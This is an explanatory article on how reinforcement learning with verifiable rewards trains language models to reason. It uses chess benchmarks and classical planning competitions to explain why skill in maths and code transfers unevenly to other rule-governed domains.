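# Why AI models trained to reason on maths and code stay weak in some other rule-governed domains

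## How models are trained to reason, and what transfer means

Large language models are programs that produce text. Since late 2024, the companies that build them have trained them further, using reinforcement learning, to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. This training needs problems whose answers another program can check, and most of those problems come from mathematics and programming. The resulting reasoning-trained models have become extremely strong in these two fields but have lagged in other domains with equally exact rules, such as chess, planning and scheduling. Some of these gaps closed within months, and others remain.

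On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how regularly the prime numbers occur. Alpöge found it with Claude, Anthropic's language model. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published a day later by the communities that maintain Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, certified that the proof is correct.

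GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is much stronger at maths than at chess. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems. In early December 2026 the model's estimated chess rating was near 1,760 on the international federation's scale, the level of a good club player, and no language model had reached the 2,500 required for the grandmaster title. Ordinary chess programs overtook the best humans decades ago, so chess is not hard for computers in general. Models are improving faster at Slay the Spire, a single-player card game. Chen (2026), in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*, found that the best models win over 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest, months after they could barely win at all.

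How far skill in mathematics should carry over to such games depends on what the training changes inside a model.

### From predicting text to writing out steps

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To generate text, the software draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. The probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers called the model's parameters. Pretraining gives the parameters their first useful values. An algorithm runs the model on an enormous body of text and keeps adjusting the parameters to raise the probability of the token that really came next. That text includes a good deal of mathematics, code and chess notation, because people have written them down.

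The base model for a round of training is the model as it was before that round. One way to train it further is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions. The training process is the same as in pretraining, but the set of texts is smaller and more carefully chosen. Supervised fine-tuning works well where there are good solutions to imitate, which a person or a stronger model has to produce.

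Written steps help because a model does a fixed amount of computation for each token. If it has to give 47 × 36 with no room to work, it must get the product right more or less at once. If it can first write that 47 × 30 is 1,410 and 47 × 6 is 282, the final addition is easy, because the model reads both partial results when it picks its next token. This written working is usually called a chain of thought. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), the science writer John Pavlus describes chains of thought as streams of synthetic text that models emit on the way to an answer. He considers the science of what the systems are really doing to be far from settled, but the training method does not depend on settling it.

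That method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program called a checker (or verifier) decides whether each answer is right, and the result is the reward. Training needs only a problem and a way to check answers, not a worked solution.

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first widely used model trained to reason at length in this way. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students, OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, against 12% for GPT-4o, its general model of the time. OpenAI kept most of its training method secret. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek published its own method in January 2025, in *DeepSeek-R1*. In the paper's cleanest experiment, the researchers took a base model, skipped supervised fine-tuning and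 rewarded correct final answers, with a further reward for using the required format. The model's success rate on the same examination rose from about 16% to over 70%, and its chains of thought grew longer during training. For the finished DeepSeek-R1, the researchers added rounds of supervised fine-tuning. They also trained smaller models to imitate some 800,000 worked samples, which gave them much of the skill without reinforcement learning. Newer models have since overtaken both systems, but OpenAI still lists reinforcement learning, alongside pretraining, among the research behind GPT-6 Astra.

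### One training update, with numbers

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at one problem and two of them are right. The checker gives each right attempt a reward of 1 and each wrong attempt a reward of 0, so the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The algorithm then compares each attempt with that mean. A right attempt gets 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and a wrong one gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. These differences are the weights in the update:

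change in parameters ∝ average over attempts of (reward − mean reward) × ∇ log p(attempt)

Here p(attempt) is the probability that the model currently gives to that whole chain of tokens, and ∇ log p(attempt) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the chain more likely. A positive weight moves them that way and a negative weight moves them the opposite way. The weights sum to zero (2 × 0.75 = 6 × 0.25), so the update shifts probability from the failures to the successes. DeepSeek's version also divides the weights by the standard deviation of the rewards, here 0.43. This changes them to about +1.73 and −0.58 but doesn't change how the update works.

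Suppose the model knows only method A, which always succeeds, and method B, which always fails. Each method has a score, and the probability of choosing it is proportional to e raised to that score. The model currently picks A a quarter of the time, so take eight attempts in which two use A and succeed and six use B and fail. For A's score, the direction term is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 on an attempt that used A, and −0.25 on an attempt that used B. The two successes contribute 2 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 1.125 and the six failures contribute 6 × (−0.25) × (−0.25) = 0.375, so the average over eight attempts is 1.5/8 = 0.1875. With a step size of 1, A's score rises by that amount and B's falls by it, which multiplies the odds of choosing A by e^0.375, or about 1.45. The chance of picking A rises from 25% to roughly 33%. Real training uses the same arithmetic, with much smaller steps over a great many problems.

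If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean of 0, so the parameters do not change and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens when all eight succeed, though then there was little left to learn. If each attempt has a 25% chance of success, all eight fail about 10% of the time. At a 1% chance they all fail 92% of the time, and at one in a thousand, more than 99%. DeepSeek's base model got about one examination answer in six right before the training began, so there were successes to reinforce. This kind of learning therefore requires both a checker and a model that sometimes produces a right answer. Trainers can get round a run of failures with easier problems, more attempts, or partial credit where the domain allows it.

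If the checker tests only the final number, an attempt that reached it through a faulty argument gets the same +0.75 as a sound one. Lean avoids this problem because it rejects any proof with an invalid step, but it doesn't check whether the theorem is the one that people meant. The Lean and Mathlib communities had to check that separately. They took the statement of the Riemann hypothesis from the shared library, where experts had vetted it, and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Several proof checkers then accepted an exported copy of the proof. The whole process took about a day, although the proof is too long for a person to read through in years.

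### What makes a domain structured

A structured domain has exact states, legal moves and a goal or score. Code, chess and timetabling fit this description, as does mathematics, at least when it is written in a formal language such as Lean.

| Domain | State | Legal moves | Goal | What a program can check cheaply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal mathematics | What is proved so far and what remains | Valid steps of inference | A proof of the stated theorem | Whether every step is valid |
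| Code | The program as it stands | Any edit | The required behaviour | Whether the program passes the tests supplied |
| Chess | The position, the side to move and a few rights such as castling | Moves the rules allow | Checkmate | Whether a move is legal and who won |
| Timetable | The classes placed so far | Putting a class into an hour and a room | No clashes and a good score | Clashes and the score |

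Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, who expects the methods behind the proof to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". All four domains allow definite tests, but the tests establish different things. A valid proof completes the task, even if a better proof exists. A timetable without clashes may still be a poor one, and showing that no better one exists can take far more work than finding a decent one. Tests for code cover only the cases their writer thought of.

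A chess game produces one result after dozens of moves, and that result doesn't show which move lost the game. Checking single moves therefore requires a chess engine. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025), a test from a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses positions in which the engine Stockfish finds exactly one best move, and a model scores only if it submits that move. Trainers could use the same method to check moves and produce rewards in any quantity, but whether companies do so is a separate question.

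The domains also differ in what people have written about them. Textbooks, forums and code repositories are full of mathematics and programming with the reasoning spelled out. There are vast archives of chess games, but most list only the moves. People have usually written nothing about a particular school's timetable.

### Transfer and elicitation

Transfer is improvement on a kind of task that was absent from the training in question. A model trained on algebra problems shows transfer if it gets better at chess, but not if it only gets better at new algebra problems. Transfer is plausible because a training update reinforces whole chains of thought, including habits such as checking a result or dropping an approach that has stalled, which are useful well beyond algebra. But the same update also reinforces tricks that work only in algebra, and it does not distinguish them from the general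 habits.

A score can also rise because of changes to the harness, the software that feeds the model its observations, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. In Epoch AI's chess test, the harness passes the position to the model as a line of text and gives it a tool for submitting a move. The auditing organisation Generality Labs examined the test in October 2026 and found that several configurations of Claude often used up their token allowance without submitting a move. The second version, released that month, prompts a model to continue when its output breaks off and to answer immediately when its allowance runs out. Overall scores stayed broadly similar.

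The harness, meaning the software that runs the model, can matter more in tasks that take many turns. According to R&D World, GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games with unstated rules, using an adapter that kept the model's hidden reasoning from one call to the next. The same model would face a harder task with a harness that discarded this reasoning.

Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has, through better prompts, settings, tools or harness, without changing its parameters. Because elicitation alone can raise scores, measuring transfer requires testing the model before and after training with equally good elicitation. Suppose a base model solves 10 out of 100 timetabling problems, and solves 16 after reinforcement learning on mathematics alone. That looks like six points of transfer. But suppose the base model solves 15 when a better prompt tells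 it to list the constraints first, and the trained model still solves 16 with that prompt. The gain is then one point, which could easily be chance. Real cases are seldom this clear, because the training may itself have taught the model to list constraints, which a good prompt would have brought out anyway.

Companies rarely publish the tasks they train their commercial models on, so when a new model gets better at chess, outsiders usually cannot tell whether the skill transferred from maths or the company added chess problems to the training. In experiments, researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the training tasks themselves, though they generally do so with much smaller models.

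Four explanations for the uneven results are in play, and more than one can be true of the same domain:

- Models are weak where the text and practice problems they learned from contain little of the reasoning that the task requires.
- Models are weak where no cheap and exact checker exists, or where nobody used one in training, so that reinforcement learning never rewarded success there.
- Models are weak where a task demands long search, meaning that they must try alternative sequences of moves, compare them and go back from those that fail, all while keeping a correct record of the position.
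- Models are weak where the connection between model and task is poor, because the harness presents the state awkwardly, loses the model's notes or cuts its work short.

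## Chess

Language models now play complete games of chess about as well as strong club players. On the website *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, they play against each other and against chess programs of known strength, and the results give each model a rating on the scale of Lichess, a free chess server. In early December 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the language models with 2,243, or roughly 2,130 on the international federation's scale. Some of the other ratings are much lower:

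| Player and reasoning effort | Released | Rating | 95% interval | Games | Moves legal at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | November 2026 | 2,243 | 2,038–2,449 | 13 | 99.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | September 2026 | 1,996 | 1,895–2,096 | 61 | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high | November 2026 | 1,867 | 1,637–2,098 | 11 | 98.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | September 2023 | 1,643 | 1,545–1,741 | 118 | 99.6% |
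| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | July 2026 | 1,587 | 1,416–1,758 | 23 | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | April 2026 | 501 | 359–643 | 55 | 96.8% |
| Program that picks legal moves at random | – | 400 (fixed) | – | 2,003 | 100% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 148 | 33–262 | 83 | 92.9% |

Reasoning effort is the setting for how much a model may write before it answers. A player with rating R is expected to score 1/(1 + 10^((R′ − R)/400)) points per game against an opponent with rating R′, counting a draw as half a point. Gemini 4 Carbon, which is rated 247 points above GPT-6 Astra, is therefore expected to score about 81% of the points in a match between them. But Gemini 4 Carbon has played only 13 games, so the true gap could be much smaller.

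GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct plays about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, although OpenAI released it a year before o1 and it writes no chain of thought. Its skill most likely comes from game records in its pretraining text. o1 ranked below the player that picks moves at random, partly because 7% of its first attempts were illegal, and a model gets only one retry after an illegal move before it forfeits the game.

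OpenAI's later models did not improve steadily at chess. At high effort, the ratings are 1,430 for GPT-5.1, 1,072 for GPT-5.2 and 1,148 for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 fell to about 500 at its best setting, and GPT-5.6 Sol then gained more than 1,000 points within three months. Swings this large would be surprising if chess skill simply came with skill in maths and code.

Written reasoning helps during play. GPT-5.1's score drops from 1,430 to 487 when it has to move without a chain of thought. More reasoning helps only up to a point. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 1,225 at low effort, 1,507 at medium, 1,587 at high and 1,495 at extra high, and the last three scores are too close to tell apart.

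Google's models do best at present. Versions of Gemini fill the nine highest places among the language models on the Lichess scale. By February 2026 Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash also held the top two places in the chess ranking of Kaggle Game Arena, a platform that Google DeepMind and the data-science site Kaggle launched in 2025. According to the chess news site Chessdom, the platform's first chess ranking used text input and no tools, with more than 40 matches for each pair of models, and OpenAI's o3 won the exhibition tournament held alongside it. *Mixture of Masters* (2026), a paper on chess language models, explains that the models get no list of legal moves and forfeit the game if they fail to give a legal move in four attempts. In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Kelly (2026), a product manager at Google DeepMind, attributes the Gemini 3 models' play to pattern recognition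 and intuition, but does not mention whether the company trained them on chess.

### Finding one move

Epoch AI's Chess Puzzles tests one decision at a time instead of a full game, using 100 positions that appear nowhere else. To create them, a program plays the first six moves of a game at random, and Stockfish continues at a randomly drawn strength. Stockfish at full strength then searches the finished game for positions with a single best move that the weaker player missed. Epoch discards positions where that move just captures an undefended piece or trades a piece for a more valuable one. About one simulated game in five yields a usable puzzle.

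When Epoch published the test in December 2025, no model from the leading companies reached 40%. By July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 64%, the highest of 55 models, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). This score is for the first version of the test.

For comparison, Epoch asked five people to solve 20 randomly chosen puzzles each, without an engine:

| Player's rating | Correct | Average time per puzzle |
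|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 75% | 2.0 minutes |
| 2,035 | 75% | not reported |
| 2,265 | 50% | 3.2 minutes |
| 1,700 | 47% | 6.5 minutes |
| 2,000 (online) | 40% | 6.8 minutes |

The puzzles in the human sample were somewhat harder than the full set, and AI models score 5.4 points lower on them on average. After adjusting for this, GPT-5.6 Sol would get just under 60%, less than the two best players and more than the other three. Twenty puzzles are too few for a precise comparison. A player who solves 15 of them could have a true success rate from about 53% to 89%. This uncertainty may explain why the player with the second-highest rating came third.

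GPT-5.6 Sol's puzzle score looks much better than its rating of 1,587 in full games. In a puzzle, the model has to find the best move in one difficult position and can use up to a million tokens to do so, whereas a single bad move among several dozen can lose a full game. Epoch also removes the simplest captures from its puzzles, so they are a poor test of whether a model leaves its own pieces undefended, which is how weak players usually lose.

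### Tests of older models

Many weaker models could not play a normal game. In *LLM Chess*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had 44 models play 30 games each against a program that picks legal moves at random. A model could ask for the board and a list of legal moves before moving, so it did not have to track the position or work out the legal moves itself. Models without reasoning training still won only 0.7% of their games on average and lost 72% by failing to give a valid action or move. Reasoning-trained models won 45%. DeepSeek-R1, which was strong at contest mathematics, won 23% and lost 60% through invalid actions.

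GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Max, which were not trained to reason, rarely lost to the random mover, but they drew 90% and 97% of their games. Most of these reached the limit of 200 half-moves (a half-move is one player's turn). The models could keep making legal moves indefinitely without working towards checkmate. o3 at medium effort won all 30 of its games, in about 40 half-moves each.

The researchers then matched the better models against Dragon, a chess engine with adjustable strength. o3 at low effort reached a rating of 758 on the chess.com scale, only slightly above the site's average player. That result is now out of date. In September 2025, Saplin already noted in *Can LLMs Play Chess?* that GPT-5 could beat an average chess.com player.

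*ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in over 800 games. None of them beat Maia-1100, a neural network trained to play like a human amateur, and some lost to random play. Newer models have done better, and 20 language-model entries are now rated above Maia-1100's fixed 1,628 on the Lichess scale, though several of those ratings are based on a handful of games.

### Where a move goes wrong

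To choose a good move, a model has to know where the pieces are, work out which moves are legal, look ahead to the positions each could lead to, and judge those positions. An error in any of these steps can lead to a bad move.

Most tests describe the position in Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN), which lists the board row by row. The row "r3k2r" means a black rook, three empty squares, the black king, two empty squares and another black rook. To work out that the king is on the e-file, a model has to count squares. The task is harder if the model sees only the moves played so far, because it must apply each one to work out the current position. If White has moved the king's knight and bishop off the back row, a model that still has the knight on its starting square will miss that White can castle, and it will carry the error into every later turn until something corrects it. *Chess-World-Model*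 (2026) tests this skill with 10 million games in which a model must reconstruct the full position as the moves go by. A program can grade every answer exactly, since a sequence of legal moves leads to only one position.

Working out the legal moves takes more than knowing how each piece moves. For example, a bishop that shields its king from an enemy rook may not leave the line between them, even if its diagonal is open. *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model*, a blog post by jonathan (2026), summarises results from ChessBench, another test of language models. When Claude Opus received a list of legal moves, the share of its moves that were legal rose from 8% to 73%. Computing the list was therefore a large part of the difficulty, but the model still made an illegal move more than a quarter of the time when it only had to copy an entry. These figures deserve caution, because a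 Claude model wrote the summary. They also do not hold for every harness. On the Lichess-scale website, where models receive the position in FEN and as a drawn board but get no list of legal moves, Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort plays a legal move at the first attempt 98.7% of the time.

Models that read the board correctly can still fail to look ahead. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, gave several models 1,000 tactical puzzles and asked for the best move and the line of play that should follow. They counted a move as a mistake if it cut the expected win rate by 10% or more compared with Stockfish's choice. Gemini 3.1 Pro's first move avoided a mistake in 82.5% of the puzzles, but its whole line did so in only 66.9%, so about one in five lines that began soundly contained a later mistake. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were almost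 the same.

GPT-5.6 Sol also chose a mistaken first move in 13% of 1,000 ordinary positions from human games. At that rate, it would make about five mistakes in a 40-move game, which helps explain how a model can do well on puzzles and still lose to a modest engine.

The last step, judging a position, is hard to isolate because a wrong judgment usually looks the same as a failure to look far enough ahead. Checkmate is an exception because a program can verify it. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes a model that had learned chess by imitating examples. In 100 test positions, it announced 28 checkmates that did not exist.

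### What training on chess adds

Further training made that model play legal moves more often without clearly making it a stronger player. After imitation alone, 38% of its moves were legal. Reinforcement learning with written reasoning raised the share to 52%, and a version that reasoned in internal numerical states instead of text reached 61%. Both versions stopped claiming false checkmates. But at every stage the model found Stockfish's preferred move only 9% to 10% of the time.

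Training on chess can also change the moves a model plays without producing reasoning that explains them. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives an example from a model at the end of its reinforcement learning. The model discusses moving the king to f2 and then, in general terms, using the rooks, but it answers with b2 to b3, a move it never mentions in its reasoning.

Other attempts did improve playing strength. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) used supervised fine-tuning on chess and reported a rating of 1,788 in full games against Stockfish set to limited strength. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and its results came close to those of much larger reasoning-trained models.

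The strongest result so far comes from Queen, a model with about 4 billion parameters that Bhaskar and colleagues built at Princeton. It combines a small general language model, SmolLM3, with a neural network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine. The Leela network plays at a nearly superhuman level without searching through future moves, but it outputs only move preferences and the chances of a win, draw or loss. The researchers added layers to the language model that give it access to Leela's internal representation of the board as it generates text.

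They then trained Queen in three phases:

1. Queen answered questions about chess positions, with answers that a program generated and checked. It began with where the pieces stand and went on to legal moves, captures and checks, including in positions up to eight moves ahead. On the hardest type of question it reached 96% accuracy.
2. It learned to write full analyses by imitating about 8,400 examples from GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers had used Stockfish to remove analyses that recommended an illegal move or a mistake. This gave Queen a rating of 1,782.
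3. It improved on its own analyses over seven rounds. In each position Queen proposed three moves and analysed the position after each of them, and another language model merged the three analyses into one. If Stockfish found that the merged analysis had a worse main line than Queen's original one, the researchers threw it out. Queen then trained on the rest, 150,000 to 285,000 examples per round.

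In the third phase, Queen searches one move deeper than its immediate judgment, and training teaches it to reach the same conclusion without the extra search. Its rating rose from 1,782 to 2,697, with one drop along the way. In the same test, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 2,201 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 2,071. The median grandmaster has a blitz rating of 2,730 on Lichess. Each model played only 32 games, four against each of eight engines.

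Ratings from different tests are hard to compare. GPT-5.6 Sol is rated 2,071 here and 1,587 on the Lichess-scale website, although both tests supplied the position in FEN and ran the model at high effort. Gemini 3.1 Pro is rated about 2,200 in both, but only 1,149 on ChessBench. The tests use different opponents, rating scales and prompts. The Princeton prompt asks for candidate moves and a main line, which may lead to better play. The comparison between Queen and the commercial models is more reliable because they all faced the same engines.

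To measure Leela's contribution, the researchers replaced it with a plain list of the pieces and their squares, which holds the same information as FEN. The language model then went through the same exercises. After the second phase it was rated 514, compared with 1,782 for the version with Leela, and it avoided a mistaken first move in 10% of the tactical puzzles, compared with 74%. A rating of 514 is effectively the bottom of the scale, since the researchers gave the same rating to a model that had lost all 32 games. A model that kept Leela but skipped the exercises was also rated 514, so the language model needed both a strong chess network and training in how to read it.

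The experiment is limited because the researchers did not put the version without Leela through the seven rounds of self-improvement, and a larger language model might have learned more from the exercises alone. Queen does more than add commentary to Leela's moves. In 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, it chose a different move from Leela 54% of the time. Its explanations are weaker than its play. A GPT-5.6 Sol judge gave it 2.76 out of 5 for using chess concepts correctly, against 3.61 for GPT-5.6 Sol's own analyses.

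GPT-5.6 Sol's examples turned out to be unnecessary. In another version, the researchers replaced them with analyses that a program assembled from an engine search and fixed phrases. That version started at 2,115 and reached 2,497 after three rounds, higher than the original Queen after the same number of rounds.

Excellent programs for checking chess moves have existed for decades, and researchers have used them in training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes training a model on human games and then applying reinforcement learning to chess puzzles with checkable answers. Yet o1 and DeepSeek-R1 struggled to finish a game, and GPT-5.5 played little better than a player choosing moves at random in April 2026. A checker makes a model skilled only if developers use it in training and reward the right thing. *Mixture of Masters* rewarded its models for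 legal moves rather than strong ones, to preserve the playing styles of individual grandmasters.

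## Classical planning

In a classical planning problem, an agent must find a sequence of actions that leads from a known starting state to a goal. Nothing happens by chance and there is no opponent. The rules are as exact as those of chess, and a program can check every step of a plan. Until late 2024, language models often failed at planning even with only a few objects. By 2026 the best models solved about as many competition problems as specialised planning programs did.

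### A problem with four blocks

Researchers usually write planning problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A domain file lists the kinds of facts that can hold and the available actions. A task file lists the objects, the facts that hold at the start and the facts that must hold at the end. Every action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can perform it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. All other facts stay the same.

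The best-known domain is Blocksworld, in which one hand moves blocks between towers on a table. The hand can pick up a block from the table, put one down there, unstack a block from another or stack it on another. In PDDL, the stacking action looks like this:

```
(:action stack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y))
  :effect (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (handempty)
               (not (holding ?x)) (not (clear ?y))))
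```

To stack block x on block y, the hand must be holding x, and y must be clear, meaning nothing sits on top of it. Afterwards x is on y, x is clear, y is no longer clear, and the hand is empty.

Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, a set of planning tests for language models, give an example with four blocks. The red block is on the blue one and the yellow block is on the orange one. Blue and orange stand on the table, and the hand is empty. The goal is to have orange on red. Four actions are enough:

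| Step | Action | Preconditions | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack yellow from orange | Yellow is on orange and clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds yellow; orange is clear |
| 2 | Put down yellow | The hand holds yellow | Yellow is on the table; the hand is empty |
| 3 | Pick up orange | Orange is on the table and clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds orange |
| 4 | Stack orange on red | The hand holds orange; red is clear | Orange is on red; the hand is empty |

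A program called a validator checks such a plan. A typical one, described in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026), checks each action's preconditions against the current state and tests at the end whether the goal holds. If the plan began by picking up orange, the validator would reject it at the first step, because yellow is still on top. The most widely used validator, VAL, works on any PDDL domain, so one free program can grade plans for an unlimited number of problems. Trainers can also use it as a source of rewards, as *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) does.

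GPT-4's plan for this problem was valid but took six steps, two more than necessary, because it also moved red from blue to the table, which the goal didn't require. The minimum is four because yellow has to come off orange, orange has to move to red, and each move takes one action to grasp the block and another to release it. This is easy to see here, but for larger problems, ruling out every shorter plan usually takes a long search.

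### How badly early models planned

PlanBench's main test has 600 Blocksworld problems with at most five blocks. GPT-4 solved 34% of them and InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 7%. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports a preliminary test in which people solved 78%. GPT-4 also had trouble keeping track of the blocks. Given a starting state and a list of legal actions, it predicted the resulting state correctly only 32% of the time.

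PlanBench also includes disguised problems, which replace the names of objects, facts and actions with misleading words or random strings. This doesn't affect a planning program, which uses only the logical structure. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, September 2024) reported that the best model without reasoning training, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 63% of the ordinary problems, but no such model solved even 5% of those with misleading names. Explaining in the prompt how to translate the names back raised GPT-4's score only to 10%.

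The same researchers tested o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1, in the week after its release. It solved 98% of the ordinary problems, 53% of those with misleading names and 37% of those with random strings. It solved 24% of 110 larger problems, each needing at least 20 steps. It cost $42 per 100 problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 problems on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each.

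### The competition problems

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) ran a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, and the current version includes Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model. They generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, 360 in all, so that no model could have seen these problems before. The Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks, and some plans run to more than 1,000 steps.

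Each model received the PDDL files, worked examples from two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per problem and no tools, so it couldn't write and run a search program. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem. VAL checked the models' plans, and valid plans of any length counted.

| Domain | What the plan must do | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
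|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Rearrange towers of blocks | 29 | 21 | 34 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches, allowing for allergies | 23 | 38 | 44 |
| Floortile | Have robots paint a floor pattern | 21 | 10 | 25 |
| Miconic | Take lift passengers to their floors | 45 | 35 | 36 |
| Rovers | Collect samples and images with several rovers | 31 | 14 | 16 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes onto target squares | 22 | 15 | 15 |
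| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts at a gate | 30 | 45 | 45 |
| Transport | Deliver packages with several vehicles | 33 | 27 | 30 |
| Total of 360 | | 234 | 205 | 245 |

Scorpion Maidu, which won the competition's track for finding good plans, was the strongest of the three planners in the comparison. DecStar solved 227 problems and LAMA solved 204. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 11 more problems than Scorpion Maidu. Using the best of the three planners in each domain would solve 253, slightly more than Gemini.

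GPT-3.5 solved none of the problems. GPT-4.1, which has no reasoning training, solved 20, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released four months later, solved 205. Reasoning training probably explains most of that jump, since DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model older than GPT-4.1, solved 157. DeepSeek-R1's training evidently helped much more with planning than with chess, where it usually lost even to an opponent that moved at random. But GPT-5's training may have included planning problems, so its result doesn't establish transfer from mathematics and code.

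The models' results are uneven even within planning. In Spanner, a worker walks along a one-way path to a gate to tighten nuts, and each spanner works on only one nut. Picking up every spanner on the way is enough, however many nuts there are. A model that finds this rule only has to apply it carefully, while a planner without it can spend a long time searching routes that leave the worker with too few spanners. Corrêa and colleagues observe that language models do especially well when plans repeat the same pattern of actions. In Blocksworld, for example, Gemini often puts every block on the table and builds the goal towers from scratch.

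Sokoban has no such recipe. The agent can push boxes but not pull them, so one careless push can make a problem unsolvable, and a plan has to take later pushes into account. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved a third of these problems and Scorpion Maidu nearly half. The gap is widest in Rovers, at 16 problems solved against 31. Plan length alone can't explain that gap, because the longest plan LAMA found had 1,194 steps in both Rovers and Blocksworld, and Gemini beat all three planners in Blocksworld. The Miconic results are hard to explain by search. Carrying the passengers one at a time always works, and all three planners solved every problem, yet Gemini failed nine, possibly because it lost its place in a very long plan.

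### Replacing the names with random strings

Corrêa and colleagues repeated the whole test with every name replaced by a random string. Classical planners are designed so that this change doesn't affect their results.

| Model | Ordinary names | Random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
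| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |

Ordinary names still help the models, but much less than in 2024. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote far more reasoning for the disguised problems and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens. Some of the differences are noise. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport problems with random strings than with ordinary names.

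Even with the random strings, Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often worked out which domain it was facing. It might notice, for example, that the rules describe pushing boxes around a grid and conclude that the problem is Sokoban. It consistently recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, and never recognised the other four. A model can only identify a domain from its structure alone if it has seen that domain in training. Random strings therefore remove the help a model gets from the meaning of words, but it can still benefit from having seen the domain before.

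Recognising a domain doesn't seem to have made much difference to Gemini's score. Its total fell from 104 to 97 in the four domains it recognised, and from 141 to 134 in the other four. This is fairly good evidence that the model wasn't just recalling a known strategy once it had identified the domain. It's weaker evidence that training data didn't matter, because a model can benefit from familiar material without naming it, and all eight domains were public before these models existed.

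Unpublished domains are a better test of transfer. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) included two new domains among its five. It described each problem in ordinary language and checked every action against a hidden PDDL model. The best combination of model, prompt and software solved 78% of the solvable problems when it planned offline. The best online result was 40%, and online agents mostly acted without inspecting the current state. More elaborate prompts used 5 to 22 times as many tokens as a direct request and brought no clear gain. The choice of model mattered more than the prompt or the software around it.

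### Shortest plans and extra constraints

Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, a Google DeepMind study, asked whether Gemini 3 Pro finds the shortest one. They built Blocksworld problems whose minimum length follows from a formula:

minimum length = 2 × (number of blocks sitting on top of goal blocks) + 2 × (number of goal blocks − 1)

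Moving each covering block to the table takes two actions. Placing each goal block except the bottom one on the new tower takes two more. In the four-block example, the goal blocks are orange and red, and one block (yellow) covers them, so the minimum is 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4.

The paper's summary describes near-perfect optimality, but this applies mainly to the plans that were valid, and the detailed results show many failures:

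| What grows from problem to problem | Problems | Gemini: shortest plan | Gemini: valid but longer | LAMA: valid plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height, number of towers and goal blocks together | 33 | 16 | 0 | 7 |
| Number of towers, one goal block in each | 43 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Height of the towers | 48 | 13 | 0 | 2 |
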